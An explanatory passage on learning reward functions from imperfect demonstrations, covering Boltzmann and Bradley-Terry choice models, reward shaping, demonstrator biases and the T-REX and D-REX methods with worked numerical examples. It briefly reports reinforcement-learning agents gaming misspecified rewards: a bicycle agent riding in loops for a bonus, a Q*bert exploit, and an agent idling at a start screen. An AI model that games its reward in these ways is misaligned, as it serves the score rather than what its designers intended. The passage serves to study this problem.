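# Learning a Reward Function from Imperfect Demonstrations Before Any Online Training

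## Demonstrations, rewards and learning the reward first

Reward learning is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot, or a program in a simulator) learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In reward learning, a program infers the reward from data on behaviour, so a programmer does not have to write it by hand. The data are often demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or a program attempting the task. Researchers can fit a reward to these recordings before the agent that will optimise it takes any action. However, demonstrators make mistakes, and the fitted reward may score those mistakes as part of the goal.

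### The basic terms, in one small task

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates reward learning with a robot that has to reach a goal on a grid partly covered by a rug. A simplified version with invented numbers is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

The robot's state is the cell it occupies, and its actions are moves to neighbouring cells. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run from start to goal. The reward function assigns a number to each step. Suppose it gives −1 for every move, a further −3 for moving onto a rug cell, and +10 for reaching the goal. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. The straight route takes four moves, two of them onto the rug, and has a return of 10 − 4 − 6 = 0. A detour of six moves avoids the rug and has a return of 10 − 6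 = 4, so the best policy takes the detour.

The general form of such a task is a Markov decision process. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) defines it as also including transition dynamics, which give the probability of each next state after an action, and a discount factor γ, which sets how much distant rewards count relative to near ones. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. In the rug task, γ is 1 and every move succeeds. The action value Q(s, a), which recurs below, is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards.

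### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

Suppose the designers have recordings of a person steering the robot, but no reward function. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, a form of supervised learning that needs only the recordings. It picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable in the states where the person took them. Its known weakness is compounding error. One wrong move can put the robot in a cell that appears in no recording, where the policy has nothing to copy, so further wrong moves become more likely. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give compounding error as the reason cloning imitates poorly when demonstrations are few.

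Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses the same recordings to infer a reward function, which ordinary reinforcement learning can then use to train a policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", but recordings of real people seldom show optimal behavior.

One reason to learn the reward first is that it can be reused. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). If someone moves the rug, a cloned policy keeps making the old moves, but a reward that penalises rug cells still favours routes that avoid the rug, and retraining can find one. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui, 2025) tested this kind of transfer on simulated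 control and assistive-robot tasks, and the learned rewards successfully trained behaviour in instances of each task that were not in the data.

The other reason is that an agent can use a learned reward to outperform the person who supplied the data. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020), a table-tennis robot trained on a learned reward returned the ball 32% faster than in the user's demonstrations, with 40% more topspin. A cloned policy has no comparable way to improve, because it is trained to reproduce the user's own stroke.

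Inferring a reward does not bring this benefit automatically. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, point out that most earlier methods searched for a reward under which the demonstrations look close to optimal. If the person in the recordings walks across the rug, such a method tends to infer a reward that makes crossing the rug a good idea. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This classic guarantee is also of little use when the expert performs poorly.

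To do better than the demonstrator, the learner needs information about which behaviour is better. Brown and colleagues supply this as a ranking of the demonstrations. *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (2024) also uses a ranking. Its policy trained on a reward learned from pairwise preferences succeeded 80% of the time, compared with almost 90% for a policy trained on the true reward. On one of its tasks, learning a reward good enough for that result took 6,525 pairwise preferences.

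### Two formulas for imperfect choice

A learner that wants to read a goal out of imperfect behaviour has to assume something about how choices go wrong. The usual assumption is the Boltzmann choice rule:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / [sum over all actions b of exp(β · Q(s, b))]

The probability that the demonstrator chooses an action is proportional to the exponential of β times the action's value, where β measures how good an optimiser the demonstrator is. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains that β = 0 describes a person who acts at random, and that as β grows without limit, all the probability moves to the best actions. Xu and colleagues call such a demonstrator soft-optimal. In their version, β is 1 and the values include a bonus for keeping later choices random.

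There are at least two ways to justify the exponential. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) derives it by assuming that a person perceives the worth of each option with a random error that follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. Jeon and colleagues instead assume that a person settles for a choice that is, on average, within some margin of the best. The Boltzmann rule is the most random pattern of choice that fits this assumption, and a wider margin gives a lower β.

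Both derivations describe a person who errs more often when the stakes are small and who favours no particular mistake. Neither accounts for improvement with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that the rule models an inability to optimise and does not by itself model learning, so modelling a demonstrator who improves between recordings requires a further assumption.

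The second formula is the Bradley-Terry rule. It applies when someone compares two whole trajectories, τ₁ and τ₂, with returns G(τ₁) and G(τ₂):

P(τ₂ preferred to τ₁) = exp(β · G(τ₂)) / [exp(β · G(τ₁)) + exp(β · G(τ₂))]

This is the Boltzmann rule with two options, using trajectory returns in place of action values. The probability of preferring one trajectory depends only on the difference between the two returns. In the rug task, the detour's return is 4 higher than the straight route's, so a judge with β = 0.5 prefers the detour with probability 0.88, a judge with β = 1 with probability 0.98, and a judge with β = 0 with probability 0.5. Brown and colleagues leave β out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, and train a neural network to predict returns that make the given rankings as probable as possible.

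The learner can use either formula to infer the reward by applying Bayes' rule, which weights each candidate reward by how probable it makes the observed choice. Suppose the rug task has two candidates, the intended reward and a rival under which crossing the rug carries no penalty. Under the rival, the straight route has a return of 6 and the detour 4. The learner considers only these two routes, starts with equal confidence in both candidates, and sees a person cross the rug once. If it assumes β = 0.5, its confidence in the rival rises from 50% to 86%. If it assumes β = 0.1, which describes a much more careless person, its confidence rises only to 58%. The conclusion it draws from the same recording therefore depends heavily on how competent it assumes the demonstrator is. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that overestimating β is particularly harmful.

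### Changing a reward without changing the best policy

Two reward functions can differ in every entry and still lead to the same optimal behaviour. For example, one may be the other multiplied by a positive number or changed by potential-based shaping. A learned reward therefore only has to match the intended one up to these changes.

Designers originally wanted shaping to speed up learning by giving extra reward for signs of progress, but carelessly chosen bonuses can backfire. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop instead, because the loop kept earning the bonus. The rug task can go wrong in the same way. If the robot gets a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal and no added penalty for steps away from it, it can pace back and forth forever, gaining 2 on each step forward and losing 1 on each step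 back.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found the form that avoids the problem. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. For a move from state s to state s′, add

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Along a trajectory each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything between the two ends cancels. After T steps, what remains is γ^T · Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) completes the argument. The first state does not depend on the policy, and over an unlimited horizon the other term shrinks to nothing if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best one stays the best.

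Let Φ in the rug task be minus the number of moves to the goal. Each move closer then adds 1 to the reward, and each move away subtracts 1. Both routes start at a potential of −4 and end at 0, so both gain 4. The straight route's total reward rises from 0 to 4, and the detour's from 4 to 8. Pacing back and forth adds nothing. For tasks that end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) adds the usual condition that the potential is zero in every final state. Otherwise the leftover term could favour one ending over another.

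*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except positive linear rescaling may make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

Xu and colleagues use the fact that shaping preserves the difference in value between any two policies, which means a learned reward only has to come close to some shaped version of the intended reward. However, the theorem applies to a term added to a reward that is already correct, and a learned reward usually replaces the task reward. Bahrpeyma notes that the guarantee does not carry over to a replacement unless some explicit construction links it to the task reward.

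### Three uses of a pre-trained reward

Reward pre-training means fitting a reward function to recorded data before the agent's online training starts. How designers then use that function determines how long any errors in it last.

Researchers can freeze the learned reward before training a policy on it. Brown and colleagues fit their reward to ranked demonstrations, then train a policy on it without human supervision. The resulting policies often score more than twice as high as the best demonstration. A frozen reward takes few resources to use, but training cannot correct its errors.

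Some methods start from the pre-trained reward and refine it online. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, take a store of low-quality behaviour, label every step with the lowest reward the environment can give, and train the reward model on those labels. Human feedback is then used to refine a model that already scores poor behaviour low. Xu and colleagues refine their reward through adversarial imitation learning, which alternates between updating the policy and updating a reward that separates the policy's behaviour from the expert's. They show that pre-training the policy alone helps little, because the reward still starts out random and its error dominates the early rounds.

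Researchers can also treat the reward learned from demonstrations as a prior, a set of initial beliefs that they weigh against later evidence. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined prior knowledge with an expert's actions to obtain a probability distribution over reward functions, whereas other methods return a single one. Jeon and colleagues extended the idea to mixed feedback. Each demonstration, comparison or correction contributes its own Boltzmann factor with its own β, and the learner multiplies the factors together. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, and comparisons were the most informative later. Because a prior retains its uncertainty, later feedback can overturn a weak conclusion more easily than a confident one.

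### What "without environment interaction" covers

Brown and colleagues state that their method learns a reward "without any environmental interactions". The claim is accurate, but it covers only the step in which a program fits the reward to stored data.

The Bradley-Terry rule makes that step possible because its denominator contains only two trajectories, and both are in the data. For a single demonstration, the denominator of the corresponding formula includes every trajectory the person could have produced, so the learner has to know or estimate what else the environment allows. Adversarial imitation learning compares the expert with the current policy, so the policy has to act before each update of the reward.

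The claim covers only how the reward is learned, not how the demonstrations were produced or how the policy is trained afterwards. For their simulated walking robots, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward for 64,000 simulation steps, saved it at regular intervals, and ranked recordings of each saved version's behavior by their true returns. After learning the reward, they trained the final policy by trial and error in the simulator. Sun and van der Schaar reserve the term offline inverse reinforcement learning for a stricter setting, in which no further interaction is possible and the policy must also be learned from the stored data.

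### The aim or the flaw

A reward fitted before online training therefore depends heavily on the recordings. The learner in the earlier example assumes β = 0.5 and chooses between the intended reward and the rival, which has no penalty for crossing the rug. If the demonstrator wants a clean rug and slips at random, about as often as the rule predicts, eight recordings might show seven detours and one crossing. The learner then favours the intended reward by more than 600 to 1. If the demonstrator wants a clean rug just as much but crosses it every time out of habit, the learner assigns more than 99% probability to the rival after three recordings, and that probability rises with each further recording.

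A reward learned from flawed data may capture the flaws instead of the demonstrator's aim. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes this danger as "fitting the reward model to artifacts of bias". An agent that optimises the rival reward would also cross the rug every time, although the demonstrator wanted the rug clean.

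## Four ways a demonstration can fall short

A demonstrator may make random slips, lack the skill or information to do better, or have habits that systematically bias their actions. A dataset may also combine demonstrations of unequal quality from different people. All four problems can lower the return of the demonstrations, but they cause different errors in the inferred reward.

### The same choices under three explanations

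Suppose a demonstrator faces the same choice many times and picks option A 80% of the time and option B 20% of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule, the ratio of the two probabilities is exp(β · D), where D is the value of A minus the value of B. Taking logarithms gives

β · D = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39

A learner that assumes β = 1 therefore infers that A is better by 1.39.

If the demonstrator's β is really 0.5, the true advantage is 2.77. The learner ranks the options correctly but infers an advantage half that size. As long as the same β applies to every choice, all the inferred value differences shrink by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same.

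Now suppose β really is 1, but a bias adds 2 to the demonstrator's preference for A, perhaps because A's reward comes immediately and B's comes later. Then D + 2 = 1.39, so the true advantage of A is −0.61. B is the better option, and the inferred advantage has the wrong sign. A policy that fully optimises the learned reward always picks A, so it does worse than the demonstrator, who picks B 20% of the time.

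More choices of the same kind do not show which explanation is right. The standard error of the estimate falls from about 0.25 after 100 choices to about 0.025 after 10,000, but the estimate converges to 1.39 whether the true advantage is 1.39, 2.77 or −0.61.

### Random noise

Random noise, the kind of error that the Boltzmann rule describes, varies from one choice to the next. In *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, Huo, Wang and Xu attribute it to limited attention, faulty judgement or observation errors, and note that its strength differs between people.

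More data helps against this kind of error. If A is better by 0.2 and β is 1, the person picks A 55% of the time. With five recordings, there is about a 41% chance that the person picks B more often and the learner gets the order wrong. With 1,001 recordings, that chance falls below 0.1%.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that with unlimited data a Boltzmann learner with the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly, provided it has the right transition dynamics and discount factor. Overestimating β is still harmful when there are only a few recordings, because the learner treats slips as strong evidence and commits to a conclusion too early.

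The theorem also requires β to be the same everywhere, but people choose more reliably in some situations than in others. Suppose a demonstrator works in a familiar kitchen and an unfamiliar workshop. In the kitchen, the better option is worth 1 more than the alternative and β is 3, so the person picks it 95% of the time. In the workshop, the better option is worth 2 more but β is only 1, so the person picks it 88% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout infers a gap of 3 in the kitchen and 2 in the workshop.

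The learner still finds the better option in each room, which agrees with another of Skalse and Abate's results: a learner recovers the optimal policies if every action has some chance of occurring and the best action is the most likely one in every state. But it gets the trade-off between the rooms wrong. If a robot later has time to do only one of the jobs properly, it will choose the kitchen and lose 1 unit of intended reward. So even pure noise can distort a learned reward, and more recordings don't fix this because they only bring the estimates closer to 3 and 2.

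Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes replacing the single β with a function β(s) that varies by state. This does not work with one demonstrator, because a small gap with steady choices looks identical to a large gap with noisy choices. Lerner therefore uses several people who share a goal but differ in where they are skilled. Even this may not be enough in the example above if everyone is steadier in the kitchen. The evidence is also thin, because Lerner reports an informal check on simulated agents in a grid and did not run most of the planned experiments.

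### Limited skill or information

A demonstrator who chooses sensibly can still do badly if they have not noticed the best option or cannot carry it out. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shop that sells peanuts in an expensive, flashy packet and in a cheaper, plainer one that holds more. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

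The mistake is in the denominator of the Boltzmann rule. The shopper was really choosing from a set of one, so she would have bought the flashy packet whatever she thought of the other, and her purchase doesn't show which she prefers. A learner that includes both packets in the denominator counts every purchase as evidence for the flashy one, so more shopping trips of the same kind strengthen the false conclusion. Recordings from a shop that displays both packets equally well would help.

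Missing skill has a similar effect. If the joystick in the rug task cannot steer sideways, the operator drives over the rug every time, and a learner that does not account for this limitation infers that the operator does not mind. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans warn that an observer who wrongly assumes people can take an action may infer that they strongly prefer not to take it. Their example for missing information is a person who walks to a café without knowing that it has closed. A learner that assumes full knowledge would infer that the person wanted a walk, when they wanted a drink.

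The damage depends on what the robot gets wrong about the person's options. In the worst case that Freedman and colleagues found, the person picks the best option available, but it is the worst option in the set the robot assumes, so the robot infers the opposite of the true reward. They also proved that the harm averages out to zero if the person would give the same demonstration from the real set and the assumed one, and every mismatch is as likely as its reverse. That symmetry is unlikely with real people, who tend to overlook the same things repeatedly.

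### Systematic bias

A systematic bias pushes behaviour in one direction even when the person has good options and the relevant facts. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) simulated several such biases by changing how an agent plans its route through a grid.

- A myopic agent plans only a few steps ahead, so it goes to a small reward nearby and never considers a larger one further away.
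- A hyperbolic discounter gives too much weight to immediate rewards. Such a person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow. A naive discounter does not foresee this reversal and gives in to temptation on the way. A sophisticated one foresees it and takes a longer, more dangerous route to avoid the temptation.
- An overconfident agent thinks the most likely outcome is more likely than it really is, so it walks close to a penalty. An underconfident agent makes an unnecessarily wide detour.

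Each of these can mislead a learner that expects noise to be the only flaw. The overconfident agent seems to care little about the penalty, and the underconfident agent seems to care about it more than it does.

Steinhardt and Evans show how extra data can make a learner's inferences worse. In their simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last possible day. The learner infers how much she values finishing, given that a day's work lowers her utility by 1. One version assumes that Alice is optimal apart from random noise. After she has waited for six days, it is very confident that finishing is worth less than 1 to her, in other words that she does not care about the task. When she finally does the work, its estimate returns almost to where it started, because it now attributes all her behavior to heavy noise. A second version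 also allows for hyperbolic discounting, and it never becomes confident that she does not care.

The second learner did better because its candidate explanations included the right kind of bias. Knowing the exact strength of the bias may matter less. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming the right type of bias, even with the wrong parameter, is often enough to improve greatly on the Boltzmann assumption.

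*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* gives a more favorable assessment of the Boltzmann rule, finding that it can approximate many systematic biases if the learner fits β to the person. This stops working in the 80/20 example, where a lower β makes A's inferred advantage larger and a higher β makes it smaller, but no positive β makes it negative.

A learner can correct the sign if it gives different choices different values of β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* does this for comparisons, using a language model to estimate the probability that each choice reflects a bias and lowering β for the suspect ones. Suppose 80 of 100 choices favour A, and the 20 that favour B keep a β of 1. The inferred advantage of A over B is then positive only if the choices of A have a β above 0.25. Below that value, it is negative, as it should be. But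 the correction depends entirely on the language model recognising that A is the biased choice, since the choices themselves do not show it.

### Data pooled from people of unequal quality

Pooling recordings from different people is a fault of the dataset, and it can mislead a learner even if every recording has a simple explanation. An 80/20 split between A and B appears if 60% of the recordings come from experts who always pick A and 40% come from novices who pick at random. It also appears if 80% come from people who always pick A and 20% from people who always pick B because they want something else. A learner that treats the pool as one person infers an advantage of 1.39 for A in both cases, although nobody in the pool picks A 80% of the time.

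Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, proved that when everyone supplies the same number of recordings, a standard method called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning produces a policy that performs only as well as the average demonstrator. Adding more data in the same proportions doesn't change that average. Some methods tolerate a few poor demonstrations without labels, but Brown and colleagues point out that these methods need a majority of expert demonstrations to identify the anomalous ones.

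It helps to know who made each recording. Beliaev and Pedarsani use this information to estimate one shared reward and, for each person, a precision, which plays the role of β, and a deviation from the shared reward, which represents bias. In one grid test, the simulated demonstrators visited one rewarded corner too often. The standard method overvalued that corner, and their method removed the bias. Across 121 combinations of precision and bias, their method performed 30.3% better than the standard one on average.

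The simulation drew each person's deviation at random around zero, so the biases partly cancelled out, which made the task easier. If everyone shares a bias, the learner can move it from the individual deviations into the shared reward without changing any predicted choice. Adding more people therefore helps with individual quirks but not with mistakes that most people make. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that other rewards can fit the data as well as the true one, and that they cannot guarantee recovering the true one.

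### When a learned reward inherits a bias

A demonstrator may repeatedly depart, in one direction, from the behaviour that best serves their own goal. A learned reward inherits this bias when it scores the departure above the better behaviour even with unlimited data of the same kind. A policy that optimises the reward then reproduces the departure. In the 80/20 example with a bias of 2, B serves the person's goal better, but the learned reward scores A 1.39 higher than B, however many choices it is trained on.

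The condition about unlimited data separates inherited bias from estimation error. When five noisy recordings happen to favour the wrong option, the learned reward is wrong, but more recordings correct it. The distorted trade-off between the kitchen and the workshop remains even with unlimited data, but it is not an inherited bias, because the demonstrator did not tend to choose the wrong option in either room. The error comes from the learner's assumption that β is constant.

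A lasting limit on skill or information makes a person depart from their own goal as regularly as a bias does. If a shopper always overlooks the cheaper packet, a reward learned from her choices can reproduce that oversight.

The definition refers to the demonstrator's own goal so that it excludes people who want something different from what the designers want. If a demonstrator picks A because they prefer it, a reward that favours A describes them correctly. If that reward is far from the intended one, the designers need a different demonstrator, because better inference will not fix the mismatch.

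### The driver who takes the long road

A driver might always take the long road to work, although the short road is ten minutes quicker. If he wants to arrive quickly but wrongly believes the short road is closed, a reward that favours the long road reproduces his mistake. If he takes the long road because he likes the view, the same reward accurately describes what he wants. Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar case, in which someone takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. The person may have a false belief about the drug, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects.

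The recordings of the commute are the same either way, and Shah and colleagues cite a proof that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish a bias from a preference. Applying the definition requires finding out what the driver would do if he knew the short road was open, for example by telling him and seeing whether he switches. If he believes the short road is closed but likes the view enough to take the long road anyway, the reward has inherited nothing from his false belief, because that belief did not affect his choice.

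A harder case is a driver who resolves every evening to take the short road but every morning takes the long one, because it passes a bakery. Like a hyperbolic discounter, he wants different things at different times. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* assumes that people have true preferences, which they would express if they were not biased, but someone has to decide which of this driver's preferences is the true one. A reward function that favours the long road has inherited a bias if his true preference is the evening one, but reflects what he wants if it is the morning one.

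## Rewards learned from ranked demonstrations

Recordings of the driver's commute cannot show whether he takes the long road by mistake or by choice, but a ranking can. If someone who knows what the driver wants compares a trip by each road and ranks the short one higher, the learner has evidence that does not depend on the driver's habits. In 2019 and 2020, researchers developed several methods that learn a reward from rankings. In some, a person or a known score provides the ranking, and in others a program generates it from the demonstrator's own behaviour. The source of the ranking largely determines whether the learned reward can avoid the demonstrator's bias.

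### Turning a ranking into a reward

T-REX, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation, is the 2019 method with which Brown and colleagues outperformed their demonstrations. It has four steps.

1. Someone orders the demonstrations from worst to best. Twelve demonstrations, the number used for each Atari video game, give 66 pairs. The method needs only the states in each recording, so it also works on video that does not show the demonstrator's actions.
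2. A program picks two demonstrations at random, cuts a short snippet from each, and labels the snippet from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. Thousands of repetitions turn a handful of recordings into a large training set.
3. A neural network learns to give each state a reward, so that the better snippet in each pair has the higher total.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the frozen reward.

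The third step uses the Bradley-Terry rule with β = 1. Suppose the network's rewards add up to 2 over the better snippet and 1 over the worse one. The rule then gives the correct order a probability of e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the totals were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training therefore raises the reward of states that are more common in the better snippets. A reward of zero everywhere would make any demonstration look optimal, but it has a loss of 0.69 on every pair, so training also moves away from it.

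Some snippet labels are wrong because a poor game can contain a good passage. For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues required the snippet from the better game to start at least as late in its game as the snippet from the worse one. This prevents the program from comparing the late stages of a poor game with the opening of a good one, and it improved the results. They also hid the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the network could not use them.

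### How far the policies outran the demonstrations

T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven of the eight Atari games. Each T-REX score below is the best of three training runs, which somewhat overstates the method's typical performance.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
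| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

Brown and colleagues also tested three simulated walking robots, measuring how far each one travelled. In the worst set of demonstrations for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the best recording covered 12.5 units. The policy T-REX learned from that set covered 46.9, and a policy trained on the intended reward covered 199. On the four-legged Ant, T-REX did much worse than its demonstrations. With the better of two sets, its policy covered 7.3 units, while the best recording covered 54.6.

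The learned reward caused the failures. On Ant, its predictions correlated only weakly with the true returns. On Pong, it assigned higher reward to long games that neither side clearly won.

In Q*bert, the policy scored highly even though the learned reward predicted true returns poorly there too, so a high score does not prove that the reward is right. The policy had found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration contained.

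### Who supplied the ranking

The ranking used for all these scores came from the true returns of partly trained agents, so it had no errors. Brown and colleagues then relaxed these conditions in several tests.

- They swapped neighbouring recordings in the ranking for Hopper, a one-legged robot. Performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order.
- They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare videos of the Atari games. Each pair received six judgements, and the most common answer became the label. Depending on the game, these labels matched the true order for between 59% and 88% of pairs. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, but it scored almost nothing on Enduro, where the labels were least accurate.
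- They ordered the robot recordings by when the learning agent had produced them, on the assumption that later attempts are better. The results were similar to those from the true ranking in most cases.
- They used recordings of novice human players, ranked by their true scores. T-REX far exceeded the best player on Video Pinball, with 20,000 points against 4,210, and also won on Q*bert and Space Invaders. It scored 0 against 2,600 on Montezuma's Revenge and 551 against 1,360 on Ms Pacman, games that involve mazes and competing objectives.

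The novice recordings come closest of these tests to real human error, but the game's score still determined their ranking. None of the tests used a judge with a known systematic bias. Such a bias would not cancel out over many pairs as random swaps do, and a majority vote would not remove it if all six voters shared it. Even without biased judges, learning from rankings can leave a constant error in the reward, as shown by a 2026 proof explained in a later section.

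### Making a ranking out of noise

Ranking demonstrations takes human effort and is hard when they are all of similar quality. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removes the need for a person to rank them. Its method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), trains a policy on unranked demonstrations by behavioural cloning, then runs that policy in the environment with different amounts of noise. At noise level ε, the policy takes a random action with probability ε and the cloned action otherwise.

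D-REX ranks the resulting trajectories by noise level, with the least noisy at the top, and passes them to T-REX. For the simulated robots, one demonstration became 100 ranked trajectories, five at each of 20 noise levels. The idea is that whatever becomes rarer as noise increases is probably something the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

The paper also gives a condition under which a learned reward guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. The policy trained on it beats the demonstrations on average if

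(best possible return) − (demonstrations' average return) > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

Both returns use the intended reward. The term e is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and γ is the discount factor. The term d is the largest gap between the learned policy and the optimal policy in any feature's expected discounted total. If γ is 0.99 and e is 0.01, the second term on the right is 2, so even when d = 0, the guarantee holds only if the demonstrator falls short of the best return by more than 2. If e is 0.1, the shortfall must exceed 20.

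The condition makes sense because a poor demonstrator leaves more room for improvement and an accurate reward makes that improvement easier to achieve. But checking the condition requires knowing the intended reward. The condition is also stricter than necessary, because a harmless rescaling of the reward counts as an error. Most importantly, it takes the size of the error as given, so it does not show that ranking by noise keeps the error small.

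D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. Its return was 973 on HalfCheetah, compared with 188 for the best demonstration, and 2,072 on Hopper, compared with 1,168. These D-REX returns are again from the best of three runs. The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14.

Some of the improvement on the games came from staying alive. Brown and colleagues trained a comparison agent on a reward of 1 for every time step, and its scores on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert also exceeded the best demonstration. D-REX did better still on all three, and it learned to play Enduro and Seaquest, where the comparison agent scored 0 and 1. However, D-REX also needed recordings of an agent doing nothing, ranked at the bottom. Without them, the learned reward function often gave a small reward for staying alive, and the trained agent sometimes stayed at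 the start screen to collect it.

### When more noise improves the result

D-REX assumes that more noise makes behaviour worse. Brown and colleagues tested this by adding noise to policies cloned from partly trained agents, and average returns fell almost steadily towards those of random play. The agents had been trained on the intended reward, so their remaining mistakes were unlikely to resemble a person's habitual mistakes.

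Suppose a demonstrator chooses between two routes, one worth 2 and the other worth 10, and always takes the one worth 2 out of habit. The cloned policy does the same. A policy that chooses at random takes each route half the time and averages 6. At noise level ε, the average return is 2(1 − ε) + 6ε = 2 + 4ε, so more noise always increases the average return. D-REX ranks the noisiest trajectories last, which is the reverse of the correct order here.

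The reward it learns can be calculated exactly for an example with three noise levels, 0, 0.5 and 1, at which the policy chooses the habitual route 100%, 75% and 50% of the time. Each combination of levels contributes the same number of pairs, and pairs in which both trajectories take the same route can be ignored because they carry no information. In the remaining pairs, the trajectory marked as better takes the habitual route 90% of the time. The loss is lowest when the habitual route scores ln 9 ≈ 2.2 more than the other, although its true reward is 8 lower.

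More rollouts (runs of the policy in the environment) only bring the estimate closer to 2.2. The learned reward has the same bias, so a policy that optimises it always takes the route worth 2. The noisy rollouts include many trips along the better route, and T-REX would learn the right preference from the same trajectories if a person who knew the routes' values ranked them.

The formula in the appendix to the D-REX paper allows for this reversal. Let q be the probability that the cloned policy picks the best action, and n the number of actions available. The probability of a mistake at noise level ε is

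(1 − ε)(1 − q) + ε(n − 1)/n

The probability of a mistake rises with ε only if q is greater than 1/n, meaning that the cloned policy picks the best action more often than chance. In the example, q is 0 and n is 2, so the probability falls from 1 to 0.5 as noise increases. Brown and colleagues then assume that n is large, which simplifies the formula to 1 − q(1 − ε). This version never falls as noise increases, so it leaves out cases where more noise leads to fewer mistakes.

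Demonstrations can be better than random behaviour overall, as D-REX assumes, and still pass on a bias. The two-route example breaks that assumption, but a longer task can satisfy it. In a task with ten separate choices like that one, a demonstrator whose habit is right nine times and wrong once earns 9 × 10 + 2 = 92, while a random policy averages 60 and the best possible total is 100. Noise then lowers the return, as D-REX requires.

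But the labels depend only on the noise level, and noise disrupts all ten habits equally often. So a learner that scores each choice separately has the same evidence for the bad habit as for the nine good ones, and rewards them all equally. The trained policy earns 92 and repeats the mistake. A plot of return against noise would look reassuring at every noise level, so it cannot rule out an inherited bias.

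### Fitting a curve instead of an order

*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) instead criticises D-REX for using the order of the noise levels but not the distances between them. If the learner can score three trajectories freely, the D-REX loss is lowest when the middle one scores exactly halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% therefore lead to the same scores as 0%, 50% and 100%, even though 1% noise may barely worsen the trajectory.

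The paper's own method, SSRR, estimates how much damage each level does. It has three phases.

1. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a policy and a reward together, produces a rough version of each from the demonstrations. The program runs the policy with different amounts of noise and scores each trajectory with the rough reward.
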